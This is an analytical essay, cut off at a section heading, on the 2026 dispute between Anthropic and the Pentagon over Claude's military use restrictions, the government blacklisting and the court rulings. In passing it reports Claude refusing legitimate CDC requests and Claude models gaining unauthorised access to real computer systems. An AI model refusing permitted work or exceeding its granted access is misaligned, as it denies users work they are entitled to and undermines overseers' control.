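# Whether AI companies can constrain military use: the Anthropic–Pentagon standoff of 2026 as a test

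## The January 2026 standoff and how it arose

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is about who sets the limits on military use of commercial AI. Anthropic is a San Francisco company that makes Claude, a large language model. Such models learn patterns from enormous quantities of text and can then answer questions, summarise documents, write code and, given the right tools, carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. By January 2026 the Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic would accept that with two exceptions, often called its red lines. It would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without further human action once someone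 has activated them.

Reuters' *Pentagon clashes with Anthropic over military AI use, sources say* (2026) brought the dispute to a wide public on 29 January. Six people told Reuters that extensive talks under a contract worth up to $200 million had reached a standstill, and three people described the disagreement over safeguards. The Pentagon did not immediately respond, and Anthropic spoke only of "productive discussions", so the story rested on anonymous sources when it appeared. Emails that came out in court at the end of June support its substance. The Pentagon's negotiator called Anthropic's guardrails "just not workable" in those emails, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026).

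Reuters called the talks an early test case for whether Silicon Valley can influence how American soldiers and spies use powerful AI. That was a reasonable description, since Pentagon officials argued that they could deploy commercial AI regardless of a company's own rules as long as they complied with US law, and that argument applies to any supplier. Anthropic had some leverage, because Claude is trained to avoid steps that might lead to harm and, as some of Reuters' sources pointed out, Anthropic's own staff would have to rework the model to suit the Pentagon. But the company also had a lot to lose, since it was preparing to go public and had spent heavily on winning national security customers. Two weeks later, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI developers, including Anthropic, to allow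 their models to be used for "all lawful purposes", even weapons development and battlefield operations.

### How a commercial model reaches military users

Claude is a general-purpose product, so the model that helps a bank summarise its contracts can, with some adjustment, help an intelligence analyst sort through intercepted messages. The main obstacle is that secret material has to stay on closed government networks, which ordinary web services cannot reach. An AI company therefore usually works through firms that already operate on those networks. A cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services runs the model on servers that the government has approved for secret work, and a contractor such as Palantir, which sells data analysis software to the armed forces, builds the model into tools that officers already use. After Anthropic hands over the model, the cloud providers and the Pentagon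 test it before anyone may use it in operations.

The conditions of use pass down the same chain. Like its competitors, Anthropic has a usage policy, the part of its contract terms that lists what customers may not do with the model. The general version forbids designing weapons, exploiting security flaws in software and watching people without their consent, among many other things. Partners who supply Claude to the Pentagon agree to a version with fewer prohibitions. The clause that permits this, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, lets Anthropic tailor the restrictions for certain government customers if it judges that the remaining limits and safeguards are adequate.

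A usage policy is a promise by the customer about how it will use the model. Claude also has trained refusals, a learned tendency to decline certain requests whatever the contract says. It can therefore refuse a request that the policy allows. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although the agency had good reasons for asking. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem.

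Anthropic addressed that difficulty for national security work with Claude Gov, a set of models for customers who operate in classified environments. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), these models refuse less when handling classified material, know more languages and dialects that matter to intelligence agencies, and interpret cybersecurity data better. So by the time the dispute began, Anthropic had loosened both the contract and the model for the military, but it had never loosened the two restrictions. The Pentagon's version of the usage policy always contained them, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the San Francisco ruling in the lawsuit that followed. The court drew much of this history from Anthropic's sworn statements, which the government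 did not dispute.

### From the first exceptions to the July 2025 agreement

Anthropic began preparing for government work in 2023 and was offering models by June 2024. *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced that two of them were available through Amazon's government cloud and its marketplace for intelligence agencies. It also contained the first exceptions to the usage policy, which allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, such as spotting covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious hacking and the design or use of weapons stayed. In November 2024, Anthropic formed a partnership with Palantir and Amazon that brought Claude into the classified systems of the Pentagon and other agencies.

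The Pentagon started using Claude Gov in March 2025, about three months before Anthropic announced it publicly. The government's confidence in the company was growing. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which a company needs to support secret projects. In June 2025 Claude received the highest cloud security authorisations for unclassified work, and in August the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, agreed to make it available to all three branches of government. The court noted that the two restrictions were in force throughout, and that the Pentagon did not then regard them as a security problem.

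The contract that Reuters mentioned dates from July 2025. Anthropic described it as a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received similar agreements. The texts were not public until a freedom of information lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to brief officials on how they expected AI to develop, take part in simulated crises, give feedback on military AI strategy and forecast the risks of their own future models. In return, the Pentagon could share test data and briefings on operations and threats.

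All four contracts mention refining models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the companies' professed limits. The phrase is awkward for Anthropic, but it proves less than Goodfriend suggests. An autonomous system may be a supply drone or a program that patches computers, and the ban on lethal autonomous warfare applied to Anthropic's work for the Pentagon when the company signed. What the contracts do establish is that Anthropic had agreed to help with warfighting. Its objection in January 2026 was to two particular uses, and it came from a company that Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called the first AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. (Dario Amodei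 is Anthropic's chief executive.)

The company was still relaxing its rules that autumn. Axios' *Anthropic plans national security expansion* (2025) reported in October that the company intended to let customers such as the Pentagon use Claude Gov for cyber operations with a human in the loop. Until then, the model had only analysed threats. Claude could also make recommendations about foreign intelligence, help produce war games and training material, and run in closed test environments where officials could explore future uses. By January 2026, the Pentagon's version of the policy permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

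### GenAI.mil and the "any lawful use" clause

The failed talks began over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own portal for generative AI, which opened in December 2025 with a specialised version of Google's Gemini. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the portal is intended for the department's three million personnel. Anthropic had been negotiating since the autumn to add Claude to it, and during the talks the Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions. The Pentagon wanted to replace them with a clause allowing the department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". This "any lawful use" clause, whose wording varies slightly, makes the law the only limit on what the customer may do.

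Accounts differ on which deal the dispute was about. The Intercept places the break in negotiations over a follow-up agreement for classified networks, while the court's account starts with the GenAI.mil portal. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) suggests that both can be right, because late in 2025 the talks about the portal expanded to cover every use of Claude, present and future. Claude was already running on classified networks through Palantir and Amazon, under terms that included the two restrictions. If the Pentagon had asked for the new clause only on GenAI.mil, Anthropic could have declined and stayed off that portal, but once the demand covered every use, refusing also put the existing work at risk.

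Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions. It says in its complaint that it "substantially agreed" to the Pentagon's proposal but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that it had neither trained nor tested Claude for autonomous killing, and that Congress wrote the surveillance laws before anyone could analyse personal data at the speed and scale AI allows. Anthropic also says that every draft of the weapons restriction it proposed would have allowed missile defence.

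That last point was the subject of an early and damaging argument. In early December Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's negotiator, asked Amodei whether Anthropic's rules would stand in the way if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) gives two versions of the answer. People familiar with the administration said that Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false". Michael later gave a similar account under oath in court, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call in real time for an exception to a red line. The court accepted that this was what Michael meant by an "approval role" for the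 company, but it found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. What was said in the meeting remains one side's word against the other's, but emails show that Michael and Amodei exchanged draft contract language and argued over the substance from 4 December to 4 March.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, made the clause a rule for all suppliers. His memo to senior leaders, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), sets out plans to make the armed forces "AI-first". One of its seven flagship projects, GenAI.mil, is meant to give personnel the leading models at every level of classification. Another, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to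 striking it.

In the paragraph that concerned Anthropic, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract through which the department buys AI services. In the same paragraph, he ruled out models with ideological "tuning" and ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. The memo does not name Anthropic or define "lawful".

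The dispute predated the memo, as the Pentagon had been asking Anthropic for the clause since the autumn. But the memo made a compromise harder, because an exception for one company would now contradict a written instruction from the secretary. Hegseth also ordered the department to give the military the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is the work of making a model reliably do what people intend). Replacing models every few months requires willing suppliers, so the Pentagon was increasing its dependence on the AI companies just as it told them to drop their conditions.

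Three days after signing the memo, Hegseth announced that xAI's model Grok would join GenAI.mil and said that the Pentagon would not employ AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars". On 16 January, Albergotti (2026), in *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies*, reported that the remark was aimed at Anthropic, citing a person familiar with Hegseth's thinking. The story, on the news site Semafor, made the tension public almost two weeks before Reuters described the standstill. Albergotti also reported that some people at Anthropic feared the military would trust the models too much and too soon, causing deadly mistakes. The day before the story appeared, Amodei had sent Michael a detailed defence of the proposed guardrails, saying that they were based on knowledge of how the models fail and were not meant to second-guess military expertise.

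Another incident that month added to the distrust. American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and according to Albergotti's sources, Palantir used Anthropic's technology in the operation. An Anthropic employee later asked Palantir how Claude had been used. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denies having expressed concern. It is undisputed in the court record that Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to the use of its tools in the operation at issue there, which the ruling does not name. Even so, a question about a secret raid was bound to look bad to officials who already suspected that Anthropic wanted a say in operations.

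### Political friction before 2026

Relations between Anthropic and the White House were poor before the standoff. During 2025 the company opposed a law, favoured by the administration, that would have stopped the states from regulating AI. In September, *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use* (Albergotti, 2025) quoted two senior officials who complained that Anthropic had turned down contractors wanting to use Claude for federal law enforcement agencies. Anthropic had done so because of its ban on domestic surveillance. The Decoder's *Anthropic restricts surveillance use of Claude models, fueling tensions in Washington* names the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement among the agencies affected. Domestic surveillance, at this stage an issue in civilian policing, was also half of the later dispute.

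In October David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning regulation bent to its own advantage. Amodei replied with a long post on what he called "inaccurate claims". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) notes that he stressed how often the company had agreed with the administration, and that he had publicly praised some of Trump's executive orders on AI. He was less conciliatory in January 2026, when, with the Pentagon talks stuck, he called the fatal shootings of American citizens protesting against immigration enforcement in Minneapolis a "horror". In an essay the same week he wrote that AI should support national defence except in ways that would make the United States more like its autocratic adversaries.

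Steven Feldstein, who studies the use of AI in war at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the standoff was "as much of a political fight as a military use issue". That seems too strong for the demand itself, since the Pentagon wanted the same clause from Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Hegseth's memo does not distinguish between friendly and unfriendly companies. Politics better explains the tone of the dispute, and perhaps how little the two sides trusted each other's assurances.

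### The main dates of 2026

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until the afternoon of 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", and on 26 February Amodei publicly refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. OpenAI reportedly completed its own deal for classified networks the same day. Hegseth's formal designation, under Section 3252, is dated 3 March. Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March. It separately challenged a second designation, made under a different law, Section 4713, in the federal appeals court in Washington. In late March the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked most of the government's measures, but in April the Washington court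 declined to suspend the second designation. Lin ruled on 27 August that the blacklisting was illegal. By early October the Pentagon had nevertheless stopped using Claude, including in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and supporting targeting.

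## The Pentagon's case that only the law should limit military use

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, has given the fullest account of why the department rejected Anthropic's terms. Michael, a former Uber executive, became under secretary in May 2025, took over the department's AI work that August and then read the contracts he had inherited. "There's 25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do," he told Pirate Wires (2026), an online magazine about technology and politics. He said the terms ruled out using Claude to plan kinetic strikes, meaning attacks with missiles, bombs or other physical force. He thought they would have suited an insurance company better than an army. He blamed the Biden administration, which signed the first deals, though the Pentagon made the July 2025 agreement under the Trump administration.

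Michael's complaint about the 25 pages was reasonable, but the Pentagon still needed a reason to reject the last two restrictions. Officials gave several, often together, and some are much better than others.

### Who answers for the use of force

In February Michael told reporters that Anthropic's position was "not democratic". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) gives his reasoning: Congress passes laws, the president signs them, agencies write the regulations and the military complies. In his view, a company that adds its own rules is making policy without having been elected to do so. President Trump and Hegseth made the same point more angrily on 27 February. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to force the Pentagon to obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth wrote that the president and the American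 people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Fox News (2026) reported that in April Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belonged to the president and the department, not to a tech company.

This argument is serious because someone who will not have to answer for a military decision has a weak claim to make it. If a strike kills the wrong people, Congress can summon the secretary of defense, voters can remove the president's party from office, and a court-martial can try the officer responsible. None of them can hold Amodei accountable in a comparable way.

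The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first term, filed an amicus brief (an argument from someone who is not a party to the case) in the Washington appeals court in April. That court upheld the second designation in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argues that a company that sells into the defence system and markets itself as indispensable cannot then decide when the country may use its technology to defend itself. She adds that operational control cannot rest with "a private permission structure". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, wrote the institute's reply when Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in August. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise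 the government and decline its business, but says it may not embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

A company that refuses to sell to the military limits it far more than one that sells with two exceptions. If outright refusal is acceptable, as Thayer concedes, the objection to the exceptions must be that they do special harm once the military relies on the product. The Pentagon did rely on Claude. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reports that defence leaders suddenly realised how indispensable Anthropic had become and saw the risk of losing access. At the time, Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems. In Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, a senior official conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive.

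But the Pentagon came to depend on Claude while both restrictions were in force. O'Neill said that Anthropic's technology went into sensitive military use and that the company "later" objected to certain categories of use. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that these events happened in the opposite order.

A contract term also doesn't take responsibility away from officials. A secretary who buys a model with two exceptions has made a procurement decision, and Congress can question him about it just as it could if he had bought an aircraft with too short a range. Officials remain accountable as long as they are free to reject the terms and buy elsewhere, as they were in this case. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move Claude off the Pentagon's systems. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, thought the obvious answer to a supplier with unacceptable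 terms was "to cancel the contract".

### Planning around a supplier's objections

Michael's second argument is that commanders have to know before an operation what their tools will do. In March he told the *All-In* podcast, as The Republic reported, that during three months of talks he would describe a scenario to Anthropic, and Anthropic would grant an exception for it. In one scenario, a swarm of drones attacks a base while soldiers are asleep, and a laser has to shoot the drones down on its own. Another concerned Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, which is to put some of its weapons in space. The system might have 90 seconds to tell a Chinese hypersonic missile from a decoy and hit it, and no human operator could do that by eye.

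Michael concluded that "exceptions doesn't work", since he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. He told Pirate Wires that he could not know every exception for a department of three million people. A Pentagon official similarly told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Michael also wanted a partner who would not "wig out in the middle".

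He believed this had already happened. He called Anthropic's question to Palantir about the Maduro raid the "trigger point" and took it as an attempt to obtain classified information. He also said Anthropic had implied that it might withdraw the software, or add a guardrail, if it disapproved of an operation. Anthropic called this account false and said it had raised only routine technical matters with partners. The San Francisco court could not tell from the government's record whether the question concerned Claude's performance, morality or law, or something else. It noted that Michael had identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop Claude's use.

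On Michael's own evidence, this episode had little to do with the two restrictions. His memo of 2 March, the four pages on which the government based the designation, apparently refers to the same incident, and it describes the use as "clearly permitted" under the existing terms. So what worried him was a supplier that asked questions about a permitted use. An "any lawful use" clause would not have prevented that, because a company can sign such a clause and still have misgivings after a raid. The government's lawyers later came close to admitting this when they told the court that their concern about tampering existed regardless of the department's contractual rights. (Whether Anthropic could have interfered with a model it had already delivered is a separate, technical question.)

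The reliability argument is therefore a good case against discretion but a weaker one against rules. Officers routinely plan around prohibitions, such as an ally closing its airspace or a treaty banning a munition. They cannot plan around an answer that depends on who answers their call. This is why the two sides argued so bitterly over one hypothetical question.

### The missile question

In Albergotti's account of the December 2025 exchange, Michael asked Amodei about incoming hypersonic missiles, and Amodei told him to check with Anthropic during the attack.

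A second version appeared within days in *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. A defence official said the meeting took place in January and the hypothetical weapon was a nuclear-armed intercontinental missile. The official characterised Amodei's reply as "You could call us and we'd work it out."

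Michael told the story himself twice in one week in early March. He told Pirate Wires that Anthropic had said missile defence might be an exception, "but just call me every time". On the podcast, he said Anthropic had agreed to the exception, and he did not mention having to call.

He gave the most important version in a sworn statement on 24 March, when he said the department "would have to call Anthropic in real time" for an exception to a red line. He was explaining why he had accused Anthropic, in his March memo, of demanding an "approval role in the operational decision chain".

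Anthropic has consistently denied that Amodei gave any such answer and said that its drafts always allowed missile defence "and similar uses". Amodei told Hegseth again on 24 February that Claude could automate missile defence.

Nobody outside the room can settle what Amodei said. In August, CDR Salamander (2026) complained in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, a naval blog post, that there were few first-hand reports from either side. Michael told Pirate Wires that "20 people in that room" could confirm his account, but the court's order cites only his own declaration for it. The date and weapon differ between versions, but this is not very damaging because anonymous officials relayed some of them. A bigger problem for Michael is that in one of his own tellings, Anthropic granted the exception outright.

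The two accounts may also be compatible. Michael's sworn account is of a remark in a meeting, while Anthropic's point about missile defence concerns its written drafts. Someone at Anthropic may have said "call us" when given an unexpected example, and the company may then have written the exception into the contract so nobody would need to call. This is a guess, but it fits Michael's statement to Pirate Wires that Anthropic was "amenable" on Golden Dome.

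If Anthropic had insisted on a telephone call, Michael would be right to call the condition absurd, because 90 seconds to respond to a missile leaves no time to consult a supplier. But a sensible buyer judges an offer by its latest written draft, and the emails released in court suggest that the drafts were converging. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) shows that Michael wrote on 14 January to revive talks that had stalled for weeks, partly because Amodei had been ill. In another message he asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". On the morning of 4 March, after reading Anthropic's latest draft with the department's lawyers, he wrote: "I think we are very close here." By then Hegseth had signed the formal designation. It is hard to believe that Michael would have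 described a contract as close if it still required a call to Anthropic during an attack.

It would also be easy to cover both of Michael's favourite examples, incoming missiles and drones, with an exception for defence against uncrewed weapons. He is right that no list of exceptions can be complete, but the restriction existed to exclude harder cases, such as an autonomous attack on a defended position with people in it.

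### One supplier's terms and everyone else's

The Pentagon was negotiating with four AI developers at once, so officials also had to consider what the others would ask for. If Anthropic could keep two restrictions, Google and OpenAI might each want different ones. A military tool may draw on several models, and Hegseth's January memo calls for new models within 30 days of their public release. If each developer set its own terms, an analyst might find that a task allowed one day was forbidden the next because the software had switched suppliers. Subcontractors would also have to track these differences.

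There was reason to expect the demands to spread to other companies. Sources told Axios that executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of Amodei's concerns about military use and might fear that their engineers would revolt. Of the three rivals, only xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful use" at every classification level. One official acknowledged to Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for the other negotiations.

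Hegseth undercut this argument when he met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors. He said those vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power". If that was true, they were unlikely to imitate Anthropic, and the Pentagon could have let it go. Otherwise, several of the companies that knew the technology best had similar concerns, which gave the Pentagon more reason to examine those concerns.

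The argument also depends on the restrictions being bad. When every supplier adopts a restriction, it has a larger effect, whether good or bad. The Pentagon could also have had uniform terms without removing every limit, by writing one standard clause on autonomous weapons and surveillance and offering it to all four companies.

In February Michael compared the dispute to 2018, when Google withdrew from Project Maven, a programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after protests by its staff. Google later returned to military work, and he hoped Anthropic would also come round. But the comparison suggests that the Pentagon can manage without a company that refuses, since the military continued Maven with other suppliers. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that by October Michael had ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon.

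### The claim that existing rules are enough

Officials insisted throughout that Anthropic was worrying about things the military would not do. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", and did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". Michael pointed to democratically enacted surveillance laws and to years of departmental regulations on autonomy.

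The Pentagon has a decent reason to refuse even a promise not to do something it has no wish to do, because such a promise gives the AI company a say in what the words mean. A department that never intends to spy on Americans may still not want to argue with a supplier about whether a particular database search counts as spying.

Michael's remarks show how much depends on those meanings. Parnell said the Pentagon did not want weapons without "human involvement", yet Michael wanted lasers and interceptors that fire with no human decision about each target. These statements are consistent only if switching the system on counts as human involvement. Anthropic's restriction was about weapons that choose and attack targets after that point. On surveillance, Michael complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people", which he found hypocritical because the company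 buys databases and scrapes the internet to train its models. He evidently did not consider such collection to be the mass surveillance that Parnell had ruled out, but it was exactly what worried Amodei. So the official assurances covered less than they appeared to, whatever the law turns out to forbid. The regulations on autonomy are also the department's own, and a future secretary could rewrite them.

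### Whether a limit agreed in advance is a veto

The government repeatedly described what Anthropic wanted as a veto. Michael's memo says that by restricting operations beyond what the law requires, Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto". Hegseth wrote that the company's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A veto normally lets its holder choose whether to block a decision when it comes up, whereas both sides agree to a contractual exclusion beforehand, and it applies to every operation, including those the supplier would have supported. The San Francisco court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for more than such an exclusion.

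The charge fits better in two places. If each exception had needed Anthropic's consent at the time, as Michael swore, the company would have held a full veto in those cases. Vague wording also leaves room for pressure. A supplier that thinks its customer has crossed a line can complain, sue or decline to provide the next model, and the threat matters when models go out of date within months. Thayer similarly says that a supplier's ability to withhold or condition its technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. Clear definitions and a written list of exceptions would reduce that risk but not remove it. An "any lawful use" clause would not remove it either, because a company that has signed one can still decline to renew.

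Other arms suppliers also limit what the military can do, though usually by different means. Some limits are built into the design, such as a missile's range. Others come from warranties, as when an engine maker guarantees its engine only within stated temperatures. Licences often leave the rights to technical data with the manufacturer, so the armed forces may need its help to repair equipment they own.

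Anthropic's weapons restriction resembles the engine maker's rating, since Amodei based it on how the models fail. One of Axios' sources noted, however, that a model's behaviour is harder to predict than a metal's tolerance for heat, which is a reason for caution. The two limits also differ because an air force can run an engine past its rating in an emergency and accept the risk, while Anthropic's terms forbade the use altogether. The Pentagon could fairly have asked for the same freedom if it did its own testing and took responsibility for the results. Michael seemed open to something like this when he told reporters that he wanted guardrails "tuned for military applications".

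The surveillance restriction has no equivalent in engineering, because Anthropic objected mainly to the purpose, however well Claude performed. The closest comparison is a condition the United States sets on its own arms sales. Under the Arms Export Control Act, foreign governments may use the American weapons they buy only for approved purposes, such as legitimate self-defence and internal security. The US government does not regard this as seizing command of its customers' armies. But the seller there is an elected government, and Michael's complaint is that Anthropic is not.

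## Anthropic's case for two fixed restrictions

Amodei agrees with Michael that an AI company should not run military operations. In his public statement of 26 February, Amodei wrote that "the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions". He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". He repeated the point on 5 March, after the Pentagon had formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the two exceptions concern "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

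He defends the two restrictions for different reasons. He objects to giving Claude control of weapons mainly because it makes mistakes, but he objects to mass surveillance because Claude would be good at it. Better models would therefore make him less worried about weapons and more worried about surveillance.

### What Anthropic was willing to sell

Anthropic and the Pentagon did not dispute most of what Anthropic offered the military. In the February statement, Amodei lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the work Claude already did. He supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and Anthropic already allowed offensive cyber operations. He calls partially autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and the only weapons he ruled out were those that "take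 humans out of the loop entirely". According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard* (2026), Anthropic wanted a human to remain in the kill chain.

Amodei also wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, the exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. Michael's best-known examples, the drone swarm and the incoming missile, were hypothetical. This supports Anthropic's claim that it was asking for little. It also suggests that the restrictions had not yet protected anyone, so both sides were arguing about what the Pentagon might want later.

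In February, Amodei called the choice of contractor the Pentagon's "prerogative" and promised to help it switch to another supplier without disrupting military operations. But he offered to supply Claude during the switch on the terms Anthropic had proposed, so both restrictions would have stayed in force until the switch was complete. On 5 March, when American forces were in what he called "major combat operations", he offered Claude at nominal cost, with continued help from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the switch took.

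Some of the friction may have come from the drafting. Late on Sunday 15 February, Amodei wrote to Michael that "some of our intent may have gotten lost" as the two sides traded legal language. The email appears in *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), published by Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that publishes correspondence from public records.

### Why Anthropic would not let Claude control weapons

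Developers don't specify what a large language model should do in every situation, and it can respond sensibly thousands of times and then fail on a case that looks ordinary to a person. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that such models can depart from their trainers' goals or reflect mistaken judgements in their training data. The risk grows when a model acts with little or no supervision. An analyst has a chance to notice a mistake in a summary, but a weapon that picks its own targets may kill someone before anyone can check.

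Amodei made this argument in his 15 January email to Michael, where he attributed the proposed guardrails to the models' "edge cases, and failure modes" (edge cases are unusual situations at the limit of what a system can handle). In the February statement, he said that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons and that he would not "knowingly provide a product" that endangered American troops and civilians.

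Anthropic said it had never tested Claude for autonomous killing, so its judgement about that use must rest largely on how the model fails at other tasks. On 30 July, for example, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The government conceded in court that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. That concession undermined the case for singling out Anthropic, but it does little to show that such models are fit to choose targets.

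At least one competitor seemed to agree. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told CNBC on 27 February that he mostly trusted Anthropic and suggested that most of the field shared its red lines, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI reportedly completed its own Pentagon deal the same day, so Altman's remarks are better evidence of what AI developers think of the technology than of what they will insist on in a contract.

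The harder problem for Anthropic is that "not reliable yet" is a reason for a temporary restriction, and its restriction had no end date. Amodei accepts that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but his statement includes no error rate, test or deadline for ending the ban. He also doesn't say how well a machine should perform compared with people. A model that misidentifies one target in a thousand is unfit if a trained soldier does better, but it could be better than an exhausted soldier or an unguided shell.

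An open-ended ban can still be reasonable. Regulators keep a new airliner on the ground until its maker has shown that it is safe, however long that takes. But an aviation regulator is a public body with published standards. Under a usage policy, Anthropic would judge its own product and decide when to lift its own ban. It had relaxed its rules on foreign intelligence in 2024 and on cyber operations in 2025, which suggests that it would not keep the ban forever. Even so, the Pentagon would have had to trust the company's judgement about the timing.

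Amodei responded by offering joint research on making these systems more reliable, an offer he says the Pentagon did not accept. The research would have let the department help produce the evidence but would not have given it a say in the final decision. A clause ending the ban once Claude passed tests both sides had agreed on would have answered the objection better.

Amodei's essays also give reason to doubt that Anthropic would drop its objection once Claude became reliable. In January, while the talks were stuck, he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of powerful AI. His "main fear" there about autonomous weapons is that too few "fingers" will be "on the button", with one person, or a handful, able to operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He argues that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and that people often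 have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a later essay of his, adds that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders, whereas professionally trained humans are more likely to object.

More reliable weapons would not solve this problem and could make it worse, because they would do exactly what their commander ordered. Amodei touches on it only briefly in the February statement, where he praises the "critical judgment" of professional troops and says that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today". He relied mainly on the reliability argument with the Pentagon, which was more tactful because it did not imply that American leaders might turn an army of drones on their own people. But the essay was public, and the Pentagon included it in the official record it compiled to justify its measures against Anthropic. An official who had read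 it could reasonably suspect that better models would not satisfy the company.

In the later essay, Amodei describes what might be enough. Autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, should respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. A legal review panel or the courts might control an off switch, or developers might train the systems to seek out and obey legitimate oversight. He would also ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States. These proposals would give the decision to public institutions, which partly answers Michael's complaint about unelected executives. But they came too late for the negotiations, and they are much more demanding than a test of accuracy.

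### Surveillance that the law did not anticipate

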